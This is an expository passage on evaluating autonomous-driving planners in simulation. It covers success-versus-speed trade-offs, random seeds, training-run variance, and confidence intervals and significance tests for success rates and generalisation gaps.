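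A planner can score well on avoiding collisions and badly on completing the task, or the reverse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested several planners on leaving a highway at an exit. One baseline, which hands control to a rule-based driver whenever the learned planner behaves unsafely, avoided collisions in 97.8% of drives but took the exit in only 0.1%. When the task was to merge onto the highway, the same baseline merged in 89.3% of drives but stayed collision-free in only 48.2%, so at least 41% of its drives included both a successful merge and a collision.

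Cui and colleagues report two displacement errors for C-TRAIL and a success rate with a tolerance of 2 metres. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned and reference positions over the drive's ten steps, and final displacement error is the distance at the last step. In recorded traffic, the natural reference is the path the human driver took. Cui and colleagues don't say what the reference is in the simulator, where no human drove, or whether the 2-metre tolerance applies to the average or the final error.

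A collision score and a displacement score can disagree in both directions, so neither can be calculated from the other. Suppose the displacement limit applies to the final position. A planner that safely changes lanes where the reference car stayed put ends up 4 metres to the side and fails. A planner that averages 0.3 m/s more than the reference also fails, because it finishes 3 metres ahead after ten seconds. A planner that stops 1.8 metres too far forward passes, even if it hit a car whose bumper was 1.5 metres beyond the reference position.

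Displacement error is a less reliable measure of safe driving when there are more lanes, because extra lanes offer more safe paths that differ from the reference. Cui and colleagues varied lane count and density separately for C-TRAIL, but scored this experiment only by displacement. On the four-lane highway, raising the density setting from 2 to 3 increased the average error from 0.68 to 0.74 metres, and adding a fifth lane increased it to 0.78. Both changes are smaller than the ±0.11-metre interval around the first figure, and displacement error does not show whether the car crashed more often.

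### High success at low speed

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used small language models to drive the ego vehicle in highway-env. At each decision, the model received the car's speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. Time to collision is the gap to another car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 30-metre gap closing at 5 m/s gives 6 seconds. One model, Gemma3-12B, avoided collisions in 91 of 100 drives, but it never changed lanes and its speed score was 0.07 out of 1.

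That score is

speed score = (average speed − 20) / (30 − 20)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. A score of 0.07 therefore means 20.7 m/s, or about 75 km/h, which is slow for this road but not a crawl. The prompt had told the model to aim for about 30 m/s when that was safe.

Anvar and colleagues suggest that the simulator rewards slow driving, because faster cars pull away from the ego vehicle and leave it with little to hit. This is easy in highway-env because the ego vehicle starts behind all the others.

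The table gives more of the highway results, with the speed scores converted to metres per second. In the last two rows, a language model rated each decision during training, and its rating made up half of the reward. The trained DQN planner then drove without the language model.

| Planner | Drives without a collision | Average speed (m/s) | Lane changes per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 20,000 training steps | 63% | 28.3 | 9.0 |
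| DQN, 50,000 training steps | 89% | 26.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B driving | 87% | 22.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemma3-12B driving | 91% | 20.7 | 0 |
| DQN, 50,000 steps, rated by Qwen3-14B | 57% | 27.8 | 7.8 |
| DQN, 50,000 steps, rated by Gemma3-12B | 99% | 22.6 | 1.2 |

The three slowest planners averaged 92%, and the three fastest averaged 70%. Even the ordinary DQN planner became slower as it became safer, so some of the apparent gain in skill may just be caution.

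The same trade-off appears in the LORD study by Ye and colleagues. On the four-lane road, the baseline rewarded only for surviving had one crash fewer than GRAD but averaged 610 metres to GRAD's 930. On five lanes at density 2.5, both planners had the same success rate, completing 15 of 17 drives, but GRAD travelled 931 metres and the baseline 568.

Driving slowly stops helping once the traffic is slow too. On five lanes at density 3, the survival baseline crashed one more time than GRAD and covered 424 metres, compared with GRAD's 665. Ye and colleagues also added a speed reward to the text version of LORD. With this reward, LORD lost one success in 17 on the four-lane road, but its distance rose from 682 to 926 metres. On the hardest road it gained one success, and its distance rose from 493 to 716 metres. A difference of one drive is weak evidence, but there is no sign that speed made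 the crowded road more dangerous.

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner of the same name, which combines a small language model, trained with PPO, with a controller that keeps the car at a safe distance from others. The paper compares it with several baselines on a three-lane road at three traffic densities, using 100 one-minute drives for each. One baseline, a PPO planner with an attention network, succeeded in 94% of drives in light traffic, 22% in medium traffic and 2% in dense traffic. In light traffic, it averaged 20 m/s and made 0.06 lane changes per drive, which Shu and colleagues interpret as passive car-following.

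Shu and colleagues trained a separate planner for each density, so this collapse is not a generalisation gap. The dense-traffic planner failed even though it was trained in dense traffic. A test in light traffic alone would have made the design look almost as good as LA-RL, which scored 100%.

### Why everyone slows down in dense traffic

Low speed isn't always a sign of timidity. In a steady stream where all cars drive at the same speed, the IDM acceleration is zero. With highway-env's settings the formula becomes

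(v/v₀)⁴ + ((10 + 1.5·v)/d)² = 1

where d is the distance between successive cars in a lane, measured centre to centre. For drivers who want to do 30 m/s, a spacing of 42 metres, as at the start of DiLu's easiest configuration, allows about 19 m/s. The 31 metres of the hardest configuration allow about 13.5 m/s. Traffic in highway-env spreads out during the drive, so the difference in practice is smaller, but a planner has to overtake to go much faster than the stream.

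LA-RL's speed fell from 22.4 to 19.2 and then 17.8 m/s as traffic on the three-lane road grew denser. Between light and medium traffic, its success rate fell only from 100% to 98%, but the distance it covered fell by 16%, though some of that loss was unavoidable.

On the fixed speed scale that Anvar and colleagues use, a planner that keeps pace with traffic at 18 m/s scores 0, the same as a parked car. Dividing the ego vehicle's speed by the average speed of the cars around it, or by the speed of a reference planner on the same road, would give a fairer comparison between densities.

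### Scores to report beside the success rate

Average speed can be misleading because the worst planner can score highest. In light traffic, the fastest planner in the LA-RL study was a DQN baseline that drove fast until it crashed, averaging 26.1 m/s and succeeding in 4% of drives. Distance covered is harder to inflate because a crash ends the count, but it depends on both speed and how long the planner avoids crashing.

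*DriveVLM-RL* reports collisions per kilometre, a measure that helps to separate the two. On the hardest road in the LORD study, GRAD and the text version of LORD each crashed in 7 of 17 drives. Over the distances above, that is about 0.6 collisions per kilometre for GRAD and 0.8 for LORD.

*DriveVLM-RL* and *DriveMind* also record the ego vehicle's speed at the moment of impact. The difference in speed between the two vehicles would be more informative, because a collision at 25 m/s is much less severe if the other car is moving at 22 m/s in the same direction than if it is stationary.

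Time to collision reveals near misses even when no drive ends in a crash. Higher scores are not always better. In light traffic, the passive PPO planner scored 33, while LA-RL, which never crashed there, scored 2.5. A paper also has to explain how it averages time to collision, which is infinite whenever the gap ahead isn't closing.

Counting lane changes can show that a planner behaves differently on a new road even when its success rate changes little. Shu and colleagues also trained LA-RL on DiLu's four-lane road and tested it on the two five-lane roads. On the five-lane road at density 2.5, the success rate fell to 92.5%, from 97.5% on the four-lane road, while lane changes rose from 3.3 to 9.2 per drive. The extra lane changes may have been sensible overtaking or weaving on an unfamiliar road.

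Comfort scores would help distinguish planners with the same success rate. The usual measures are average acceleration and average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A version of LA-RL with a simpler reward matched the full version's 80% success on the hardest road, but it changed lanes 12.5 times per drive instead of 8.3, and its average jerk was 2.0 instead of 1.4, a difference passengers would notice.

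*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving (2025)* reports mean speed and mean absolute acceleration as well as success rate. In an unprotected left turn, one of its baselines had a high success rate but drove slowly, which the study attributes to a conservative strategy.

Yan and colleagues trained planners at one traffic density, tested them at six, and plotted the collision-free rate against average speed, which makes it easy to spot a planner that avoids collisions by slowing down. The plot also includes ten people who drove in a simulator under the same conditions, so the planners can be compared with human drivers at each density. However, the ego vehicle is limited to 10 m/s, which is slow for a highway.

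### Stating the loss

GRAD's fall from 69 to 10% is a loss of 59 percentage points, or the 85% relative drop that Wen and colleagues quote. Both are correct, but they can rank planners differently, and so can a third option, the factor by which failures multiplied:

| Planner | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 3 | Points lost | Relative drop | Failures multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
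| GRAD, Wen and colleagues | 69% | 10% | 59 | 85% | 2.9 |
| DiLu, Wen and colleagues | 70% | 35% | 35 | 50% | 2.2 |
| GRAD, Ye and colleagues | 94% | 59% | 35 | 38% | 7 |

The GRAD version trained by Ye and colleagues beats DiLu on relative drop, but DiLu does much better on the growth in failures. The factor of 7 is fragile because it reflects an increase from one crash in 17 drives to seven. One more crash on the easy road would have cut it to 3.5.

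Measuring the drop in success in percentage points can make a planner that starts low look more robust than it is. Cui and colleagues made some of the simulated drivers cut in aggressively and reported that C-TRAIL had the smallest drop, 8.7 points on the highway. GRAD also lost 8.7 points there, falling from 31.2% to 22.5%, and on the roundabout it lost 9.9 points to C-TRAIL's 10.4. C-TRAIL was far better on both roads, but its drop was the smallest only as a share of the starting score. On the highway, that share was 10% for C-TRAIL and 28% for GRAD.

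Scores at the 100% ceiling also hide losses, because a planner that barely survives every drive on an easy road scores the same as one with plenty of room to spare. LORD's video version and the survival baseline tied on four lanes, then finished five drives apart on the hardest road. The easier the seen configuration, the more a planner's driving can deteriorate before its score drops. Longer drives, or a seen configuration where good planners score around 80 or 90%, make this deterioration easier to detect.

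The shortfall against a reference planner trained on the unseen road doesn't depend on the starting score, but it is misleading when the reference also scores poorly. The PPO planner that Shu and colleagues trained in dense traffic scored 2%. Against that reference, a planner that crashed in every drive would fall short by only 2 points and would seem to generalise almost perfectly. Testing a rule-based planner on the same road would show whether the low score comes from the road or the reference planner. Publishing every planner's raw success rates on both roads lets readers calculate all of these measures.

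## Repeating runs with different random seeds

Training the same planner twice, with the same code on the same four-lane road, usually gives two networks with different success rates, because both training and the simulator use random numbers. A formula generates these numbers from a seed, a whole number that the researcher chooses, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Many papers report using five or ten seeds, but readers cannot interpret the count without knowing what each seed changed.

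### Where chance enters

The training seed sets the network's starting weights, the traffic it encounters during training and the random actions it tries. If nothing else differs, this seed completely determines the finished network. The scenario seed sets the other cars' starting lanes, speeds and gaps in a test drive.

Some planners also make random choices while driving. From the same start, a PPO planner that samples its actions from a probability distribution may brake in one drive and change lanes in another. Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely words. Cui and colleagues set it to 0.7 for C-TRAIL, whose search also tries out actions at random.

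How much of an experiment researchers need to repeat depends on the claim. "This trained planner succeeds in 80% of drives on the crowded five-lane road" is a claim about one frozen network, so they can test it without retraining, by running the network from many scenario seeds and letting it make new random choices in each drive.

"Reinforcement learning overfits its training road" and "LORD generalises better than GRAD" are claims about what somebody else would get by training a new planner in the same way. To test them, researchers have to repeat the training, including every step that depends on chance results, such as picking which saved version of the network to keep. For DiLu, this means emptying the store of examples and refilling it from new drives, because the crashes that happen to occur determine which corrections DiLu stores. Wen and colleagues compared DiLu with GRAD using one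 store of 40 examples, so their result is about that store.

### More drives or more training runs

Suppose researchers train K planners with the same method and run n test drives with each. The average success rate then has

variance of the mean = (variance between training runs)/K + (variance between episodes)/(K × n)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Extra drives shrink only the second term, while extra training runs shrink both.

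If a method's planners succeed in 50% of drives on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs, the variance between runs is 100. A single drive either succeeds or fails, so its outcome has a standard deviation of about 50 points and a variance of about 2,500.

| Training runs | Drives per run | Total drives | Variance from training | Variance from drives | Standard deviation of the mean (points) |
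|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 25 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 | 12.5 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

With one training run, increasing the number of test drives from 100 to 10,000 barely improves the estimate of the training method's success rate. Ten runs with 20 drives each give as precise an estimate as five runs with 200 each. A single run with 10,000 drives is also misleading, because it might measure that network's success rate as almost exactly 62% without showing that a network trained with another seed could score 45%.

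Training takes longer than testing, so the best split depends on cost. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

n = √[(cost of a training run / cost of a drive) × (variance between episodes / variance between training runs)]

With the variances above, a 12.5-hour training run and test drives of about two seconds each, the formula gives about 700 drives per network, or less than half an hour of testing. A language-model planner is slow to test but quick to train. If filling its store takes as long as 40 drives, the best number is about 30 drives per store.

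The same formula can test whether chance explains GRAD's two scores on the hardest five-lane road, 10% in the runs by Wen and colleagues and 59% in those by Ye and colleagues. If the first score averages five training runs of 24 drives each, the second comes from one run of 17 drives, and GRAD's training runs vary by 10 points, then the difference between the scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points from chance alone. The actual difference is 49 points, three times as much, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless GRAD's training runs vary far more than assumed here.

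The formula assumes that every drive starts from fresh traffic, whereas many studies reuse one short list of scenario seeds. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a fuller version for agents in small grid worlds, where the map plays the part of the starting traffic. In driving terms, for m scenarios that each trained planner drives r times, it is

variance of the mean = T/K + I/(K × m) + N/(K × m × r) + S/m

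T is the variance between training runs. S is the variance in scenario difficulty shared by all planners, and I is the variance from some scenarios being easier for one trained planner than for another. N is the variance that remains when the same planner drives the same scenario again. The S/m term depends on the number of scenarios, m, but not on the number of trained planners, K, so it is as large for a hundred planners tested on ten scenarios as for one. It cancels out when comparing two planners on the same scenarios, but it matters for any claim about new traffic.

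### How much training runs vary

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), although both groups used the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues also warned against reporting only the best few of many runs, a common practice at the time.

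*GEP-PG* (2018) repeated this kind of check with larger groups. It ran one algorithm 40 times on each of two tasks, then 1,000 times split the runs at random into two groups of 20 and tested for a difference. At most 5.1% of the tests showed a difference, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Colas and colleagues also published a method in 2018 for working out how many seeds an experiment needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) accepted that many laboratories can do only a few runs. It recommended reporting confidence intervals and the average of the middle half of the scores, which a single outlier can't distort.

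The spread in scores between runs depends heavily on the task. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) reports results for one algorithm on 21 simulated robot tasks, and the standard deviation between runs ranges from 1% to 74% of the average score. On some of the high-variance tasks, the algorithm learned nothing in a few runs.

The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the difference. For two methods, a common rule is

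runs per method ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, puts the number at 16 runs per method for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Those counts fit the rule with a standard deviation of 5 points. It also warns against using the wrong standard deviation: the variation between saved versions of one network during training can't stand in for the variation between independent runs.

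If driving planners vary by 10 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 63 runs per method, or about a month on one laptop at 12.5 hours per run. Confirming DiLu's 25-point lead over GRAD on the hardest road would take only three runs per method by the same rule, though perhaps four or five in practice, because the rule underestimates very small run counts. Five training runs are therefore enough to confirm a collapse but not to rank planners within a few points of each other.

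*What Broke & Why* and *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, seem to disagree about whether five runs are enough. *CRAX* ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measured how much the 95% interval narrowed with more seeds. On average, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and *CRAX* concludes that further seeds help little on most tasks. But an interval of ±22% is too wide to detect a gain of a few points. *CRAX* used ten seeds for its main results and found that using few seeds can understate the variance.

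*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which studies agents trained on a fixed set of recordings, reports that the variance between seeds is "small across the board". Its average variances for four tasks correspond to standard deviations of 5 to 6.6 points. By the rule above, confirming a 5-point gain with that much variation still takes 16 to 28 runs per method.

Reveron-Fonseca's study is the most useful of the recent ones for driving tests because it measures the sources of random variation separately. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network, one with memory and one without, to find a red ball in a grid, using 30 training seeds for each, and tested every trained network several times. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate. Many papers also report whether each run "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold. For this yes-or-no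 measure, 76% of the variation between runs was noise from the test episodes, and detecting the same gap would take about a hundred seeds. A driving paper that counts how many of its planners "pass" on five lanes has the same weakness.

The study also shows that repeated runs can't identify the cause of a difference. The network with memory had a real 25-point lead, but a network of the same size without memory came within 3.3 points when it also received the current time step. Most of the advantage therefore came from knowing how much time was left. Similarly, repeated runs can show that DiLu's success rate falls less than GRAD's on five lanes, but not that stored experience is the reason.

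### Which seeds papers report

Papers often don't mention repeated training runs. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, and 38 of them did not discuss multiple runs. Only 22 both trained several times and analysed the variance. *SoK* recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained networks to steer from a camera image instead of a table of vehicles, using two towns in the CARLA simulator for training and two others for testing. They trained each of 11 variants with five seeds and ran every trained network for 60 episodes in each held-out town. They calculated one success rate per network and based each variant's interval on its five rates, which is the right approach for a claim about a training method. Their best variant reached the goal in 36.6% of drives in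 one town, with an interval from 30.5% to 42.7%.

The 60 episodes cover only six routes per town, in fixed weather and with no other traffic. In the easier town, the plainest variant scored 33.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points between training runs. If the 60 drives had been independent, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Repeated drives on a route probably ended the same way, so the intervals apply to those six routes and could be much too narrow for other roads in the same town. Some of the reported averages are also impossible for five runs of 60 drives. For example, one variant scored 0.1%, which would be a third of one drive out of 300.

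In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) tested a driving network that first learns by exploring without any reward for driving well. They repeated the training with five seeds and ran 50 episodes for every combination of town, route and traffic density. Each episode took its traffic seed from a list of three and its starting-position seed from a list of five, which allows at most 15 different pairs, so each pair came up more than three times on average. If the same pair leads to nearly the same drive, 50 episodes provide about as much information as 15.

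InDRiVE's average success rate fell by 2.5 points in the new town, while those of two rival exploration methods fell by 12.7 and 14 points. The result is promising, but the tables give averages without any measure of spread. Reporting the drop for each of the five training runs per method would show whether InDRiVE's advantage appeared every time.

C-TRAIL's "5 random seeds" are harder to interpret, because Cui and colleagues don't say what the seeds vary. The settings table lists them beside the learning rate and the number of training epochs, which suggests they are training seeds. But the comparison also includes a plain tree search, which has nothing to train, so a new seed can only change the traffic or the search's random choices. Intervals in the same table may therefore measure different things for different planners. C-TRAIL also reports its highway score of 88.3% with ±1.6 in one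 table and ±1.35 in another.

*Steins;Gate Drive* makes a claim about particular planners and uses existing language models without training them, so it doesn't need training seeds. It runs every version from the same ten scenario seeds for 20 decisions. None of the planners crashed in 20 tests of different settings, but ten clean drives out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. With no crashes to compare, the study relies on speed and other measures. Across five values of one threshold, average speed was 73.3, 70.0, 72.5, 69.8 and 71.6 km/h. This irregular pattern may come only from randomness in the language model's output, and running each seed several times would have shown how large that noise is. The study proposes at least 50 matched seeds for future work.

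### The same starting traffic for every planner

Using the same scenario seeds for all planners removes some of the luck from a comparison. On the most crowded five-lane road, about one drive in five begins with a car a metre or so in front of the ego vehicle. If one planner gets five such starts and another gets two, the second has an unfair advantage. With shared seeds, both get the same ones. For planners A and B,

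variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

When both planners tend to do badly on the same scenarios, their scores have positive covariance, which makes the estimated difference between them more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) treats the comparison as a standard paired experiment, in which the researcher compares the planners within each seed. However, only the starting traffic matches exactly. Once one planner brakes and the other changes lanes, the surrounding cars react differently and the two drives diverge.

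Pairing by training seed is less reliable. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, two runs with the same starting weights and early experience, but otherwise different randomness, had practically unrelated scores. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, however, pairing by training seed helped a lot. In the harder town, the standard deviation across seeds was 4.9 points for the best variant's score and 3.9 for a rival's. If the scores had been unrelated, the difference between them would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the published interval implies only 1.2. One possible reason is that each seed also determined the routes for the 60 drives, so both variants got the same mix of easy and hard ones.

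The same scenario seed produces unrelated scenarios on roads with different lane counts, because it fixes a sequence of random numbers and not the positions of the cars. If the simulator draws 0.7 to choose a car's lane, the car goes in the third lane of a four-lane road but the fourth lane of a five-lane road. In highway-env, adding the fifth lane also shortens the distance between successive cars by about 12%.

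When only the density setting changes, highway-env's layout formula gives the same lanes and speeds for the same seed, and going from density 2 to density 3 shortens every distance by a third. Researchers can therefore compare these drives pair by pair. When the lane count changes, they can still pair results by trained planner, calculating each network's generalisation gap and then averaging the gaps.

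### Tuning on a public seed list

A fixed list of scenario seeds makes results easier to compare, but it also makes it easier to tune a planner to the list. Someone who adjusts a planner after watching it crash on the seeds listed in DiLu's published code may fix only those crashes. Turning two of the 17 drives that Ye and colleagues used from failures into successes would raise the success rate by 12 points, even if the planner is no better in new traffic. Test scenarios can also leak into training if the random training traffic happens to use the same seeds. Kou and colleagues avoided this with PADriver by using separate seeds for training and testing.

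Reveron-Fonseca's study used a stricter method. It checked that 64 new maps matched none of the 192 already in use, kept them sealed until the analysis was final, and then opened them once. The software blocked reopening them for a different analysis. The study also fixed the rule for choosing training seeds before any run began, so nobody could later drop a seed because it gave poor results.

Holding back test scenarios is even easier in highway-env, because any whole number can serve as a seed. Researchers could freeze the planner, generate a few hundred new seeds, and report the score on them beside the score on the public list of seeds, which allows comparison with earlier papers. A planner that scores much better on the public list has probably been tuned to it.

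## Confidence intervals for success rates and gaps

On five lanes at density 3, LORD's video version completed 14 of 17 drives and GRAD completed 10. Both counts would probably have been different with 17 other starts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true success rate. The right formula depends on whether researchers repeated only the drives, with one frozen planner, or the training as well.

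### One planner's success rate

The textbook interval for a success rate p measured over n drives is p ± 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n). It works badly when n is small or p is close to 0 or 100%. For example, *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, gives a margin of about ±19 points for ten trials near a 90% success rate. This matches the formula, but it puts the top of the interval at 109%.

The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. For each possible true success rate, it checks whether the observed count lies within 1.96 standard deviations of what that rate predicts, and keeps the rates that pass. The result has a closed formula:

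[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on training simulated robots, lists the Wilson interval for every possible number of successes out of ten. Nine successes give 60 to 98%, and seven give 40 to 89%. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) chose Wilson intervals because they are more stable near 0 and 100%.

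For 14 successes in 17 drives, the formula gives (0.937 ± 0.214)/1.226, or 59 to 94%. Here are the intervals for LORD's video version and GRAD on the easiest and hardest roads:

| Planner | 4 lanes, density 2 | Wilson interval | 5 lanes, density 3 | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 16 of 17 (94.12%) | 73–99% | 10 of 17 (58.82%) | 36–78% |
| LORD, video | 17 of 17 (100%) | 82–100% | 14 of 17 (82.35%) | 59–94% |

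With 17 drives, each one accounts for 5.9 percentage points of the score. Ye and colleagues describe LORD's score on the four-lane road as 5.88% higher than GRAD's, a difference of one crash. The two decimal places suggest far more precision than so few drives can give.

A Wilson interval is appropriate for one frozen planner whose test drives are independent and start from randomly chosen traffic. It doesn't account for variation between training runs or correct for a biased choice of starts, such as a hand-picked seed list.

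### Drives without a crash

A planner that completes every test drive without crashing may still have a substantial crash rate. If a planner crashes in a share c of drives, the chance of n clean drives in a row is (1−c)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for c gives an upper bound at 95% confidence of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an expression that also works for other confidence levels, such as 99%, where the bound is about 4.6/n.

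LORD completed 17 drives on the four-lane road without a crash, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is about 16% by the exact formula and 18% by the approximation. Showing at the same confidence level that a planner crashes in fewer than 1% of drives takes about 300 drives without a crash.

The medical guide also recommends asking how long the researchers followed their patients. The same question applies to driving, because 17 drives of 30 seconds add up to 8.5 minutes, which is too short to rule out a rate of about one crash every three minutes.

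### Two planners on the same road

On the hardest road, the intervals for GRAD (36–78%) and the video version of LORD (59–94%) overlap, but overlap doesn't rule out a significant difference (Altman and Bland, 2003, *Interaction revisited*). If two intervals each extend w points to either side of their estimates, they overlap until the estimates are 2w apart, but a difference of 1.4w is already significant.

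It is better to calculate an interval for the difference D = p₁ − p₂ directly. A standard method combines the lower limits l and upper limits u of the two Wilson intervals:

lower limit = D − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = D + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

For the video version and GRAD, D is 23.5 points and the interval runs from −7 to +49, so the video version could be far better than GRAD or slightly worse.

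Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for the same comparison, meaning the probability of a difference at least this large if the planners were equally good. They crashed in 10 of their 34 drives. If they were equally good, every way of spreading 10 crashes over 34 drives would be equally likely, and the chance that seven or more fall among GRAD's 17 drives is

[C(17,7)·C(17,3) + C(17,8)·C(17,2) + C(17,9)·C(17,1) + C(17,10)] / C(34,10) = 0.129

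where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Including results just as lopsided in the other direction doubles this to p = 0.26. The video version would have needed 16 successes against GRAD's 10 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Fisher's test treats the two sets of drives as independent, although both planners drove from the same 17 seeds. McNemar's test uses the pairing and ignores the seeds on which both planners succeeded or both crashed, because those don't favour either planner. Suppose only planner A succeeded on b seeds and only planner B on c seeds. If the planners are equally good, each of these b + c seeds is like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as b to c. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that McNemar's test can be more efficient when the planners tend to succeed and fail on the same trials.

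Running McNemar's test requires the outcome on each seed, and the LORD paper's tables contain only totals. The totals still narrow the possibilities. GRAD crashed seven times and the video version three times, so there are only four ways the seeds can line up:

| Seeds where only the video version succeeded | Seeds where only GRAD succeeded | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
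| 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.34 |

None of the gaps is significant. With the exact version of the test, if no seeds favour one planner, at least six must favour the other to reach p < 0.05. A paired test would suit this design better, but it couldn't make up for having only 17 seeds.

On the hardest road in the LORD study, the collision sentence led to more successes than the safe-driving sentence in all three versions, by 11 to 5 for images, 14 to 10 for video and 10 to 4 for text, with 17 drives per sentence in each version. Fisher's test gives p-values of 0.08, 0.26 and 0.08, so no single comparison is significant. Pooling the three versions gives 35 successes in 51 drives for the collision sentence and 19 in 51 for the other, with p below 0.01. This p-value is approximate because the drives reuse the same 17 starts, and Ye and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. Still, the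 consistent direction is better evidence for their reward than LORD's lead over GRAD is.

### Several training runs

Student's t interval takes in the variation between training runs. For one success rate from each of K runs, with an average m and a standard deviation s, it is

m ± t·s/√K

The multiplier t is larger for fewer runs because they give a rougher estimate of s. At 95% confidence, it is 12.7 for two runs, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

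Khanzada and Kwon used this formula in their test on unfamiliar CARLA towns. Their best variant had a standard deviation of 4.9 points over five runs, which gives an interval of 2.78 × 4.9/√5, or ±6.1 points. A multiplier of 1.96 would have narrowed this to ±4.3 points and overstated the result's certainty. *MOVER* (2026) tests a planner on 220 routes per run but trained only three times, and it correctly used the larger multiplier that three runs require.

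The t interval has zero width when all the runs get the same score, which understates the uncertainty. One of Khanzada and Kwon's variants never reached the goal in either town, so the standard deviation across runs was zero and the published interval is 0.0 to 0.0%. But with five runs of 60 drives, or 300 drives per town, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the true success rate, and the limit is higher if repeated drives on the same route tend to end the same way.

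*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives an idea of how large s can be for driving. It repeated one method in the MetaDrive simulator with new training runs, and the method's overall rate of catastrophic outcomes changed by 7 to 8 points at each of three difficulty levels. The standard deviation between runs was 12 to 13 points, which gives an interval of about ±15 points with five runs. At the hardest level, two methods differed by 12 points, about as much as the results varied when one of them was repeated.

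### Resampling whole runs or scenes

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without needing a separate formula for each kind of score. The computer draws thousands of new samples from the results, with replacement, so some results can appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. It recalculates the score for each sample, and the middle 95% of these scores form the interval.

A researcher who computes a confidence interval by resampling has to resample whole units that are independent of one another. Neighbouring frames in a recording show nearly the same traffic, so resampling individual frames would make the interval too narrow. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a planner's errors from the image regions it relied on, and they resampled whole recorded scenes for this reason. But they drew only 100 resamples, so each end of the interval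 depends on the two or three most extreme resamples at that end.

*TrajWAM* (2026), a study of a camera-based planner, compared two planners on the same routes. It calculated the difference on each route, averaged it over two training runs, and then resampled the routes within each type of scenario 10,000 times to get confidence intervals. In all four comparisons, the interval for the difference in driving score lay entirely above zero, but the interval for the difference in success rate included zero. Success is a yes-or-no measure, so detecting the same improvement takes more routes. The intervals apply only to the networks from those two training runs.

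The number of routes strongly affects the width of a confidence interval. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested an addition to an existing planner on 220 routes and found a gain of 13.6 points in driving score, with an interval from 10.1 to 17.2. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested repeated updates to planners on 56 scenarios. One planner's closed-loop score started at 0.528 and fell by 0.270, with an interval from 0.149 to 0.395. With an interval that wide, a moderate loss could be indistinguishable from zero, although this loss was large enough to detect.

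With only five training runs, bootstrapping over the runs gives intervals that are too narrow. The resampled averages vary about 11% less than they should, and the percentile method doesn't use the larger t multiplier, so its interval is only about 63% as wide as the t interval. The t interval is safer for a handful of runs. The bootstrap is better suited to dozens or hundreds of scenarios, especially for scores such as distance covered, which crashes cut short.

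### An interval for the gap

The same methods apply to the generalisation gap. For one frozen planner tested on a few drives, the formula for D works, with the seen road as p₁ and the unseen road as p₂. In the LORD study, GRAD drops from 16 successes to 10, a gap of 35 points with an interval from 7 to 59. The video version's gap is 18 points, with an interval from −4 to 41.

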